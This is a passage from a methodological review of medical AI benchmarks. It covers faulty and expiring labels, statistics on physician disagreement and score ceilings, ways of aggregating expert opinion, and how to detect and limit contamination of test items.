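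Expiry dates for labels work for any benchmark, but the period is a compromise. If labels last five years, nearly half of those based on systematic reviews might need updating before anyone looks at them, while a one-year limit would have experts spending most of their time confirming labels that are still right. A shorter period seems sensible for fields with many trials under way, as does reviewing a label early if results from a large trial come out.

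Of the four, only re-audits can catch a wrong key or a missing ECG, but they are expensive. Models can reduce the cost by choosing which items experts see first. In 2024 they were bad at this. When Gema and colleagues asked models to find faulty MMLU questions, the best F1 on college chemistry was 56%, and many scores in other subjects were zero. Ye and colleagues had more success with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. In their first check, a physician agreed with all seven flags, but had chosen which ones to review. A model's uncertainty may also help identify faulty questions. Med-Gemini was less certain on the MedQA questions that physicians considered faulty, and the models in Zhai's study became more confident after experts repaired a badly worded question.

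Faulty items don't always have to be removed. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping unanswerable questions and relabelling them "not available", so that a model gets credit for recognising the problem. One MedCalc-Bench item requires a correction to a patient's sodium level that applies only when blood sugar is high, but this patient's blood sugar was low. A doctor would want a model to point that out. The instructions would have to allow models to decline to answer, or the item would mostly measure whether they disobey instructions.

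Every correction makes new scores incomparable with old ones, so developers need to number their versions and keep the old ones available. People who report scores also need to state which version they used. MedCalc-Bench's developers have released two corrected versions, but the scores that Anthropic published for its healthcare product in January 2026 probably came from the original labels, according to Ye and colleagues, who tried to reproduce them.

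## Expert disagreement and the limit it sets on scoring

Re-audits and version numbers help with wrong labels, but two experts can label an item differently without either making a mistake. A benchmark that treats every disagreement as an error will count some defensible answers as failures, so its developers need to find out why the experts disagreed.

### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is a careless mistake. For example, a physician might misread micrograms as milligrams and mark a safe dose as dangerous. That label is clearly wrong, and the physician would probably agree on seeing the item again.

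An item can also be unclear, so that each expert fills in the missing details differently. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read case notes in stages and decided at each stage whether to diagnose, ask for more information or abstain. Most of their disagreements were about whether the note contained enough information. Agreement also varied by condition. When at least one psychiatrist diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, both did in 92.4% of cases, compared with 62.8% for unspecified dementia.

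Experts can agree on all the facts and still weigh them differently. Suppose a drug prevents two strokes and causes one serious bleed for every 1,000 people who take it. One physician would recommend it and another wouldn't, and no further trial would settle the matter, because they differ about how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke.

Finally, the evidence may leave the question open. If physicians have to mark "rapamycin gives people more healthy years" as true or false, some will rely on the mouse experiments and others on the lack of human trials. Neither label is right, although "uncertain" would be. (Offering that option doesn't end all disputes, since even trained GRADE raters differ over how uncertain a body of evidence is.)

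When two physicians label an item differently, one label is plainly wrong only if someone made a slip. A developer can often identify the cause of the disagreement by showing each physician the other's answer and reasons, then asking again. Someone who made a slip will usually correct it. If the item is unclear, the physicians' reasons will show that they assumed different things about the patient. If they differ in their values, they will accept each other's facts but keep their own answers. If the evidence is unsettled, they will probably cite different studies.

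### Where HealthBench's physicians disagreed

OpenAI's developers attributed physician disagreement in HealthBench to several causes, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations and differences in risk tolerance. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to measure how much each possible cause contributed.

HealthBench includes 60,896 physician grades, each recording whether a reply meets one of 34 consensus criteria. The 186 physicians graded 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and disagreed on 22.5% of them. This rate is high given that OpenAI chose the criteria because physicians agreed on them. Emergency referrals had one of the highest rates of disagreement (25.8%), so it is evidently easier for physicians to agree that a reply should refer emergencies to hospital than to agree on whether a particular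 reply did so adequately.

Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. They then used a linear mixed model to divide the variance in these verdicts among three sources. Variance measures how far the verdicts spread around their average.

| Source | Share of variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say "met" more often than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
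| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

The 82% residual in the table is a share of the variation in physicians' verdicts, not of their disagreement. The model has no separate term for the case, so the residual also includes differences between good and bad replies, on which the physicians may have agreed completely. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of their disagreement depends on the case.

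In the published figures, two physicians grading the same case gave different verdicts about 22% of the time. Two verdicts picked at random would differ about 35% of the time, since 77% of all verdicts were "met". Dividing 22 by 35 gives a rough estimate that disagreement over the same case accounts for a little over 60% of the variance. At least 20 of the residual's 82 percentage points must therefore come from differences between cases that physicians agreed about.

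The low figure for physicians shows that they were about equally lenient. They may still have differed in accuracy, since a physician who said "met" at random 77% of the time would look typical by this measure.

In a separate analysis, Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement. They then tested other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Result |
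|---|---|
| A few unusual physicians | Removing the votes of the seven most unusual lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points |
| Physicians grading outside their specialty | No detectable effect, but they had to guess each physician's specialty |
| The medical field of the question | No two of 26 fields differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons |
| Criteria worded as value judgements | Slightly more disagreement, explaining about 1% of it |
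| Length, wording and number of graders | Predicted disagreement slightly better than chance (0.58, where 0.5 is chance) |
| The meaning of the text, as captured by a language model | No better than chance (0.485) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% disagreement, against 13.2% where nothing was uncertain |
| Questions that medicine can't yet answer | 13.4% disagreement, against the same 13.2% |

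The last two rows show that missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Other physicians had already classified the conversations by type of uncertainty, so the categories don't depend on the grades.

The physicians were judging replies, so their agreement doesn't show that they agree about treatments when the evidence is open. Two physicians who disagree about whether a drug works may well agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. Disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, in the group of criteria about hedging, which is encouraging for benchmarks that offer "uncertain" as a label. The comparison also doesn't appear to adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying, so some of the effect of missing information may come from harder criteria.

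Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural, meaning that better rubrics alone won't remove it. This seems too strong, because they have shown only that the features they tested don't predict most disagreements. Developers may still be able to fix causes that those tests wouldn't detect, such as a misplaced word in one reply.

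The data can't show why graders disagreed, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Nearly every disagreement is one vote against one. If ten physicians had graded the same reply, a nine-to-one split would suggest a slip, while a five-to-five split would suggest an unclear criterion or a difference in values. Either could appear as a one-to-one split when only two physicians grade the reply.

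No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may reflect inconsistency within individual physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. When pathologists had first classed a biopsy as atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time. Asking HealthBench's physicians to regrade a few hundred cases would be fairly cheap and would show how much of the residual is explainable.

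### How agreement statistics mislead

Reported agreement depends partly on how many answers raters can choose from. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had 15 clinicians judge 250 items, mostly AI-written answers, images, videos and letters. OMNI has ten scales, including accuracy, safety and recognising uncertainty. Clinicians rate each from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, or mark it not applicable.

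In four tests, pairs of clinicians chose the same rating between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the two positive ratings and the two negative ones, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They conclude that much of the variation was in how strongly clinicians felt, not in whether they approved.

That is probably true, but the rise in agreement is weak evidence for it. If clinicians had picked among the four ratings at random, they would have agreed 25% of the time before the merger and 50% after it. In at least a fifth of the merged comparisons, one clinician still approved where the other disapproved or thought the scale didn't apply. The instructions may have contributed to this disagreement, since each clinician had to imagine an expert's answer and compare the AI's answer with it. Clinicians who imagined different answers would have been using different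 standards, and eight of the 15 were only "somewhat confident" that they could make such a comparison.

Kappa, which corrects for chance, has a different problem. Suppose that two physicians judge 200 claims and that each calls 180 of them true.

| | Second physician: true | Second physician: false |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: true | 165 | 15 |
| First physician: false | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 claims, or 85%, but chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is only about 0.17.

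In a real example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog should breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, but kappa was only 0.18 because they approved nearly all 60. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the numbers so that about half the dogs passed, but kept the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

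Some researchers switch to a statistic that is less sensitive to the balance of labels. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares several of these, including Gwet's AC1, which stays close to the raw agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. For the 200 claims above, AC1 is about 0.82. Cornelisse and colleagues used a weighted version of AC1 and got values from 0.49 to 0.80, which are not comparable with the kappas of other benchmarks.

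But a low kappa isn't always misleading. Of the 20 claims the first physician called false, the second called only 5 false. This disagreement about what counts as false matters if the benchmark is meant to test whether models can spot false claims, but the AC1 of 0.82 doesn't reflect it.

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, had the same problem when two physicians checked labels that GPT-5.2 had given to health questions. Both physicians considered the label reasonable for 92% to 95% of the questions, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Rajkomar and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the skewed ratings and say that the physicians genuinely agreed. The physicians did agree that most labels were reasonable, but they rejected too few to show whether they would have caught the same bad ones.

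Publishing the full table of counts is therefore best. If there is room for only two numbers, the rates of agreement on each label are more useful than kappa and AC1.

### How high a perfect model can score

If the physicians who set the labels make mistakes, a model that is always right will lose points. We can't measure how often a physician is right without a better source of labels, but we can easily measure how often two physicians agree. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses the relationship between agreement and accuracy to study how one might show that a program is better than people.

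Suppose that every item has a right answer, either yes or no, and that two physicians are each right with probability *a*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Solving this for *a*, and assuming that physicians do better than guessing, gives:

*a* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two equally accurate physicians each choose between two labels, make errors independently and agree 75% of the time, the accuracy of each is (1 + √0.5)/2, or about 0.85. A perfect model marked against one of these physicians would therefore score about 85%. It would score higher against a majority vote of three similar physicians, because the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same item.

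| Two physicians agree | Perfect model's score against one physician | Perfect model's score against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 75% | 85% | 94% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

A model can score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other, although researchers often call that rate the ceiling. Under these assumptions, a model as accurate as the physicians would score 75%, and a perfect one would score 85%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed by simulation that a model can exceed the agreement rate. They simulated two annotators who labelled items with some randomness, and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, and the model's average kappa with them was 0.35. The model had learned which label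 was more likely for each item and always predicted it, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one.

A model can agree with physicians more often than physicians agree with each other, even if it knows nothing they don't. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.6 matched physicians' scores for one set of answers 82% of the time, while physicians matched each other 77% of the time. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating such a result as an advantage of their own automated grader.

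It also follows that a grader that does as well as a physician may have room to improve. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, had a macro-F1 of 0.709, while the physicians' own scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. GPT-4.1 therefore did roughly as well as the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement between physicians caps its score, but it may not have reached that cap. With 78% agreement, the formula implies that a perfect grader would match a single physician about 87% of the time.

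These ceilings depend on assumptions, including that physicians' errors are independent. They rarely are, because some items are harder than others. Suppose that physicians are always right on half the items and guess between two answers on the other half. They will agree on all the easy items and half the hard ones, which is 75% overall. If their errors were independent, that much agreement would imply that each physician is right about 85% of the time, but each is right only 75% of the time. Something like this happens with breast biopsies. According to a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists gave the expected diagnosis in 75.3% of cases overall, but in only 48% of cases of atypia.

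Physicians may also share a mistake they learned in training. If they all trained when experts recommended putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, they could agree on every item about infant sleep position and be wrong on all of them. Hard items and shared mistakes both raise agreement without raising accuracy, so the formula will usually overestimate how accurate the labels are.

The most important assumption is that a right answer exists. Suppose the items ask whether to recommend the drug that prevents strokes and causes bleeds, and 85% of physicians would recommend it. Two randomly chosen physicians will again agree about 75% of the time, and the formula will again give 85%. But here 85% is only the share of physicians in the majority and doesn't measure anyone's accuracy. A model that shares the minority's view would score 15% without having made a mistake.

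### Turning several opinions into a label

Suppose five physicians judge the claim that a supplement lowers blood pressure, and three say "supported" while two say "uncertain". A developer could handle this disagreement in at least six ways.

| Method | Label for this claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Supported | Outvotes a minority that may know the evidence better |
| Adjudication | Whichever answer the adjudicator finds better justified | May replace several opinions with one |
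| Weighting by estimated accuracy | Uncertain, if those two physicians are reliable enough | Mistakes shared errors for accuracy |
| Keeping the distribution | 60% supported, 40% uncertain | Treats popularity as if it were evidence |
| Accepting a set of answers | Either | Makes guessing easier |
| Dropping the item | None | Removes hard questions |

Majority voting works well for correcting careless mistakes, since two physicians seldom make the same one on the same item. But when the evidence doesn't settle the question, voting records a real uncertainty as a definite answer.

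Adjudication can do better, but only if the adjudicator has something the others lacked, such as more time, the relevant trials or the reasons for each answer. Otherwise, a third physician choosing between two labels only adds a deciding vote. Adjudicators also usually see only disputed items, so they miss the errors that both physicians make. In the example with 75% agreement, both physicians are wrong about roughly 2% of items. When physicians disagree because their values differ, an adjudicator can only impose a preference.

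Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method of weighting raters in 1979. It needs no answer key:

1. Take the majority's answer as a provisional label for each item.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional labels.
3. Recalculate how probable each label is, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

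Suppose this process estimates that the two physicians who said "uncertain" are right 90% of the time and the other three 70% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "uncertain" are (0.9/0.1)² to (0.7/0.3)³, or 81 to 12.7. The minority answer therefore has about an 86% probability of being correct.

The method assumes that each item has a true label and that raters err independently. If three physicians share an outdated belief, the method rates them as accurate and the specialist who has read the latest trial as unreliable. The method also needs enough overlap between raters. If the same two physicians label every item, their disagreements can't show which of them is more accurate. For treatment claims, asking the five physicians which trials they relied on would probably be more useful.

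### Keeping the distribution of answers

In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) deliberately wrote questions on which experts would disagree. Their dataset, MENTAT, has 203 questions about psychiatric practice in the United States, each with five answer options. The 146 questions about diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one correct answer. The other 57 may have several defensible answers, and cover triage, such as whether to admit someone against their will, and documentation, such as which billing code fits a visit.

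Eight experts rated the answers to the 57 questions from 0 to 100 according to how valid they considered each one. One expert's 60 may mean the same as another's 80, so Lamparth and colleagues used only the order in which an expert ranked the answers to a question. They converted these rankings into probabilities with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength, *β*. The probability that an expert prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is:

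P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ))

Suppose three answers have strengths of 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5. An expert will prefer the first to the second about 62% of the time. The final label gives each answer a probability equal to e raised to the power of its strength, divided by the sum of these values for all three answers. The probabilities are 59%, 36% and 5%. Lamparth and colleagues also added two numbers for each expert to account for how sharply that expert separates the answers and how they tend to choose between them. One expert identified answers that were objectively wrong, such as an incorrect billing code, and the team set the probability of those answers to zero.

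The experts' agreement on individual questions ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lamparth and colleagues kept every question, including the low-agreement ones that most developers would throw out, because removing those might have removed the ambiguity they wanted to capture.

MENTAT's probabilities are less precise than they look. There were 657 sets of ratings, or 11.5 per question, but only eight experts, so some experts must have rated the same question more than once. Each question therefore has at most eight independent opinions. If five of eight experts prefer an answer, the share among all such experts could be from about 31% to 86%. But the repeated ratings could show how often experts contradict themselves, which the HealthBench data cannot.

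When Lamparth and colleagues tested models, they used the probabilities much less than they could have. Most of the commercial models didn't provide the figures needed to compare their confidence with the experts', so the main results measure only accuracy. The OpenAI and Anthropic models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 91% on diagnosis and 92% on treatment but only 48% on triage and 46% on documentation. Some newer open models did better on triage and documentation.

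Lamparth and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that models struggle with ambiguity. The models may, but in the example above, a model that chose the answer supported by 36% of the experts would get no credit, the same as one that chose an answer every expert rejected. It would be fairer to compare the models' scores with how often one expert's first choice matches that of the other seven. If this were also about 50%, the models would be doing as well as the experts.

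Scoring answers against the distribution of expert opinion works well for questions where the experts' preferences are part of what the benchmark measures, but much less well for treatment claims. If 60% of physicians believe that a supplement lowers blood pressure, that doesn't make the claim 60% likely to be true, and a model whose answer draws on the trials shouldn't lose points for rating the claim less likely to be true than the average physician does.

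Accepting a set of answers avoids this problem, and it needs fewer experts because they only have to decide which answers are defensible. But if three of five answers are acceptable, guessing will score 60%. The developer should report that baseline, and may learn more from how often a model picks an answer that no expert would defend.

### Dropping disputed items

The case for dropping disputed items is mostly practical. Experts are expensive, and a developer with 1,000 items and 200 disputes may not be able to afford to investigate them all. A disputed label is also more likely to be wrong than an agreed one. If two physicians agree on 75% of items and their errors are independent, about 15% of each physician's labels will be wrong, but only about 3% of the labels they agree on. Items with no right answer also add noise to a score. Finally, it is hard to call a score unfair if a model loses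 points only for answers that every expert would have marked wrong.

The main objection to scoring only the items that experts agree on is that it removes the hard questions, which can change which model ranks first. For example, if physicians agree on 800 of 1,000 items and a later review of the evidence settles the other 200, the model that scores highest on the 800 may not score highest on all 1,000.

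| | 800 agreed items | 200 disputed items | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 86.0% |
| Model B | 94% | 70% | 89.2% |

If a developer had dropped the items the physicians disagreed on, Model A would have ranked first, although Model B is clearly better on those items.

Dropping the items that experts disagree on also leaves many wrong labels in place when some questions are much harder than others. Take 1,000 yes-or-no items, and suppose again that two physicians know the answers to half of them and guess the rest. They will agree on the 500 easy items and, by luck, on about 250 of the hard ones. Both will be wrong on about 125 of those. The developer drops the 250 items they disagree on and keeps 750, about a sixth of which have wrong labels.

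A developer could instead keep the disputed items and report their results separately, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. The scoring should depend on why the physicians disagree. If the item is unclear, the developer can add the missing detail and ask the physicians again. If the evidence is unsettled, the label should be "uncertain", even if most of the physicians chose another label. If the physicians differ over values, the developer can write the patient's preferences into the question or accept more than one answer. The developer can reasonably drop an item if nobody can work out what it means, but should publish the number and topics of the dropped items.

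## Keeping models from memorising the test

Careful labels are of little use if a model has already seen them. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data, or in what it can look up during the test. Suppose that a model is right on a share *a* of new items and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the test. If the memorised items are otherwise typical, its score will be:

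score = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

If two models have each memorised a quarter of the test items, one with a true accuracy of 60% will score 70%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% will score 92.5%. Contamination therefore inflates weak models' scores most, and it shrinks the gaps between models that have seen the same items.

### Forms of contamination

A model can come across an answer in four main ways.

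| Form | Example | Does keeping the items private prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item | A web page that copies a MedQA question and its answer | Yes |
| A paraphrase or translation | A revision site that rewords the same question | Yes |
| The source and its conclusion | The Cochrane abstract behind a label | No |
| A search during the test | A model looks up the claim and finds the benchmark or the source | Only partly |

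*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats exact items and paraphrases as one type of contamination, because hiding the items stops both. It cites a study in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model's scores to GPT-4's level. Filters that look for matching text miss such items. The paper also adds two types to the list. The first is an old question about what a trial will find, which is no longer a forecast if the model has since read the result. The second is a new item that follows such a familiar pattern that the model can answer it without the intended reasoning.

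Few developers report on any of this. The MedCheck audit found that 88% of medical benchmarks did not address contamination, and none of the 41 documents in the survey by Angulo and colleagues addressed all five of their types. (The two people who coded those documents often disagreed about when a category applied, with a median kappa of 0.21, so the finer details of the survey are shaky.)

### Why medical items are so exposed

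Students and teachers copy exam questions widely, and people who build training data copy them again. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* compared 30,058 medical training examples with the questions in ten public test sets and removed 4,015 (13.4%) of the examples as overlapping. Only 188 were exact matches. The rest shared a run of 13 words or word parts with a test question, and some may have had only stock phrases in common.

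Models can also memorise the answers to questions about treatment claims, because systematic reviews state their conclusions in their abstracts. A developer can keep a question about vitamin C and colds private, but the relevant review's conclusion is on PubMed, in news stories and on health websites.

Models seldom store medical texts word for word. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that the medical model Meditron 7B reproduced a run of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) for 10.5% of passages from clinical guidelines, compared with 1.2% for Llama 2, the model it was built on. For abstracts of medical papers, the rate was 0.5%. But a model can remember a review's conclusion without remembering its wording.

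### Medical knowledge or recall of an item

Angulo and colleagues count earlier access to an answer as contamination only if it lets a model score by some means other than the ability the benchmark claims to measure. For example, a model may remember from the Cochrane review whether vitamin C prevents colds. Using that memory is legitimate on a test of medical knowledge, as it would be for a doctor who had read the review, but it spoils a test of how well the model weighs studies.

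A chatbot can also find a benchmark's answers through a web search. If it finds Medizin Transparent's verdict on vitamin C and passes it on, it has served its user well, but it has also copied a HealthFC label, so its answer doesn't show that it can judge a claim no fact-checker has reviewed yet.

A model should also be able to apply what it has learned to related questions. If it has learned that the vitamin C trials found no benefit, it should be able to say whether a friend who takes vitamin C all winter will catch fewer colds. A model that has memorised only one test item may get that item right and the question about the friend wrong.

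### What detection can show

Researchers can rarely inspect the training data of commercial models, so most tests for contamination examine the models' outputs. The simplest is to show a model the start of an item and ask for the rest. *MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, did this with the first half of each text. The continuations hardly resembled the originals, which the paper treats as a strong indication that the models had not been trained on the benchmark.

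A model that declines to recite a test question may still have learned from it. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a set of Korean exam questions, gave three leading models the first 35% of longer questions, and the models usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation. That seems too little evidence to conclude that they hadn't memorised the questions.

A model's ability to continue a test document is better evidence of memorisation, provided there is a control. *EarlyDx* (2026) had models continue hospital radiology reports that had been cut in half, then compared each continuation with the real ending and with a randomly chosen report. Radiologists use many stock phrases, so a continuation counts as recall only if it matches the real ending more closely than it matches the random report. Two commercial models showed a weak signal, with a longest match of 12 tokens. The researchers concluded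 that this was too little to establish memorisation but enough that they couldn't rule out earlier exposure.

Evidence of this kind has entered the dispute over whether general-purpose models beat specialised clinical tools. According to Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence says that rival models had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how many points the exposure was worth. (OpenEvidence had earlier advertised its own perfect score on the US medical licensing exam.)

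In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models only the answer options from 2,576 exam questions and asked them to write each question. Another model then decided whether the result matched the original. The best model succeeded 26.8% of the time and the weakest 9.3%.

The models probably inferred some of these questions from the options rather than remembering them. Four antibiotics that are safe in pregnancy, for example, narrow down the question considerably. Nananukul and Kejriwal accept this and treat the reconstruction rate only as a proxy. They also found that accuracy was only 7.4 points lower on questions a model couldn't reconstruct, and conclude that familiarity does not account for most of the score. But a model may fail to reconstruct a question it has seen before. People who know a friend's phone number may not recognise whose it is when they see the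 digits. Similarly, a model that easily gets from the question to the answer may struggle to get from the options to the question.

Faulty test items can give more direct evidence of memorisation. If a model repeats a wrong label that nobody would reach by reasoning, that label was very likely in its training data.

### Items from before and after the cutoff

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so researchers can compare its scores on older and newer items. *LiveMedBench* found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on online cases posted after their cutoff than on the full set, by at most 3.99 points. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used questions built from published case reports and found a larger difference. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older reports and nearly 10 points lower on those published after its cutoff.

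Both papers mention two possible causes of lower scores on newer cases: memorised old cases and missing new knowledge. *LiveMedBench* includes an experiment that helps to separate them. Qwen3-14B scored 8.7% on cases from January 2026, but 15.5% when it could consult medical sources, the same as its score on the full set. Sources can supply missing knowledge, so outdated knowledge may explain most of Qwen's drop. With access to sources, GPT-5.2 regained only 0.3 of the 2.4 points it had lost.

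The newer cases may also be harder. Researchers can check this by comparing models with different cutoffs. If every model's score falls on cases from the same month onward, the cases probably changed, but if each model's score falls at its own cutoff, the cause is more likely in the training data. Newly written questions about long-settled facts would help distinguish memorisation from outdated knowledge, because outdated knowledge can't lower a model's score on them.

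### Changing the item

Rewording a test item should lower the score of a model that has memorised its wording, but it can also lower the score of a model that hasn't. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), physicians altered details of specialist consultations in ways that should not have changed the advice. All the models did worse on the altered cases, even though none showed signs of having memorised the originals. A steady score after rewording doesn't rule out contamination, because models can learn test items from paraphrases.

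If a benchmark supplies studies, as MedEvidence does, a developer can ask the same questions without them. If the score barely falls, the model doesn't need the studies to answer, and a high score is poor evidence that it can weigh them. This comparison doesn't show whether the model remembers the question, remembers the review behind it or is guessing well from the topic.

The developer can also reverse the result in the supplied study and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the model is relying on something other than the study. That isn't always a mistake, since a careful reader should be suspicious of a single study reporting that statins raise cholesterol. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) instead takes the questions and trials from MedEvidence and replaces the treatment with a made-up word, another medical treatment, something non-medical or a poison. The answer has to come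 from the trials when the treatment is a made-up word. It is much less clear what a model should say about a poison, because faithfully following the altered trials means recommending something dangerous.

### None of the other answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options instead. They replaced the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. Six models answered both versions, reasoning step by step.

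All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how much. These figures are imprecise because there were only 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's loss of 8.8 points, for example, has a confidence interval from 2.7 to 18.9.

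Bedi and colleagues argue that removing the correct answer from the options should not affect a model that reasons through the question, so the drops in accuracy suggest that the models rely on familiar patterns. The drops are large enough to be worrying, but memorised questions may not be the cause. A model that had memorised an answer might even do better on the altered version, because it could detect that the answer was missing.

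The altered question is also harder, because a model has to rule out every remaining option instead of just picking the best one. This is difficult in MedQA, where the correct answer is often the "most likely" diagnosis or the "best" next step, and the runner-up may look acceptable. Models may also have learned from other exams that "none of the above" is seldom the answer.

To help tell these explanations apart, the researchers could make the same change to newly written questions as a control. If scores fell just as far, memorisation would not be the reason. It would also help to know how far doctors' scores fall. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results are similarly ambiguous. When they removed the answer options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, but writing an answer that matches the key is harder than picking it from a list, even for someone who has never seen the question.

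All six models in Bedi's study date from early 2025 or before. The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy, so newer models, nearly all of which are reasoning models, might lose even less.

### Marker strings and private test sets

The easiest protection is a canary, a long random string that developers put in every file of a benchmark so that AI companies can filter those files out of their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was almost certainly trained on the files. But a canary doesn't protect questions that somebody copies without it, and companies may choose not to filter.

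Keeping the items private is more effective. Wu and colleagues published some of their cases and withheld the rest. To see what leakage would look like, they put the public cases into one model's prompt and trained another model on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models being evaluated showed this pattern, and scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.95.

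This rules out wholesale memorisation, but a model that had memorised a tenth of the public cases would be much harder to spot. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it would be just as high if every model gained five points on the public cases.

To detect smaller leaks, developers need to know how scores on the public and private items compare before anything has leaked. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public and 112 private items. Its 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public items. Its developers rightly say that this comparison is not a test of contamination, but it gives later researchers a baseline. A future model that scores five points higher on the public items would be unusual, because few of these models did so.

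Private items have drawbacks too. A set of 112 items gives imprecise scores. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it and trusting the company not to keep them. Angulo and colleagues stress that a private test doesn't help if the evidence behind it is public, which is the case for nearly every treatment claim.

### Items from new documents

Developers can also write items from documents published after a model's training cutoff. In *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from 58 drug labels, 50 trial records and 54 clinical guidelines, all dated between January 2024 and February 2025. By the paper's counts, only 922 of the benchmark's 2,280 question-answer pairs are original. The others include versions with rewording, abbreviations, typing errors or a different age or sex.

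Each question came with the relevant document, so this mainly tests reading. OpenAI's o1 scored best on drug labels, with an F1 of 0.92 for overlap with the recorded answer. On trial records, the best F1 was only 0.57, from the small Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the errors there were "Not available" replies when the answer was in the text.

A recently dated document may still contain old information. One published example is a question about the starting dose of Iclusig, a leukaemia drug on the market since 2012. The manufacturer had revised the label, but a model could easily have learned the dose from an older version. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out contamination, because medical knowledge builds up over decades.

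It is also unclear how thoroughly experts checked the labels. The paper says in one place that they reviewed a subset of the pairs and in another that they reviewed all of them. One sample question asks whether kidney impairment rules out a guideline's recommended treatment, and the recorded answer is "yes". That looks doubtful because the guideline's list of abbreviations includes a measure of kidney response, which suggests it is about treating kidney disease.

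Checking questions thoroughly is affordable, but it has to be done again for every update. Wang, Guo and colleagues plan to refresh LiveClin twice a year. For the current edition, 239 physicians spent nearly 1,800 hours checking model-written questions, at a cost of about $42,000, or $23 per case.

Results of trials that haven't finished yet are the safest labels of all, but they cover only what somebody is testing.

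### Items that models write and check

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, which can produce a new exam on demand. Six leading models from late 2025 wrote difficult multiple-choice questions and judged all of them, including their own. A question passed if at least four of the six models judged it logically valid and at least four rated its medical accuracy 3 or more out of 5. They continued until each model had 50 valid questions, and then all six took the resulting exam.

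| Model | Share of its questions that passed | Score on the 300-question exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.8% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 91.7% |
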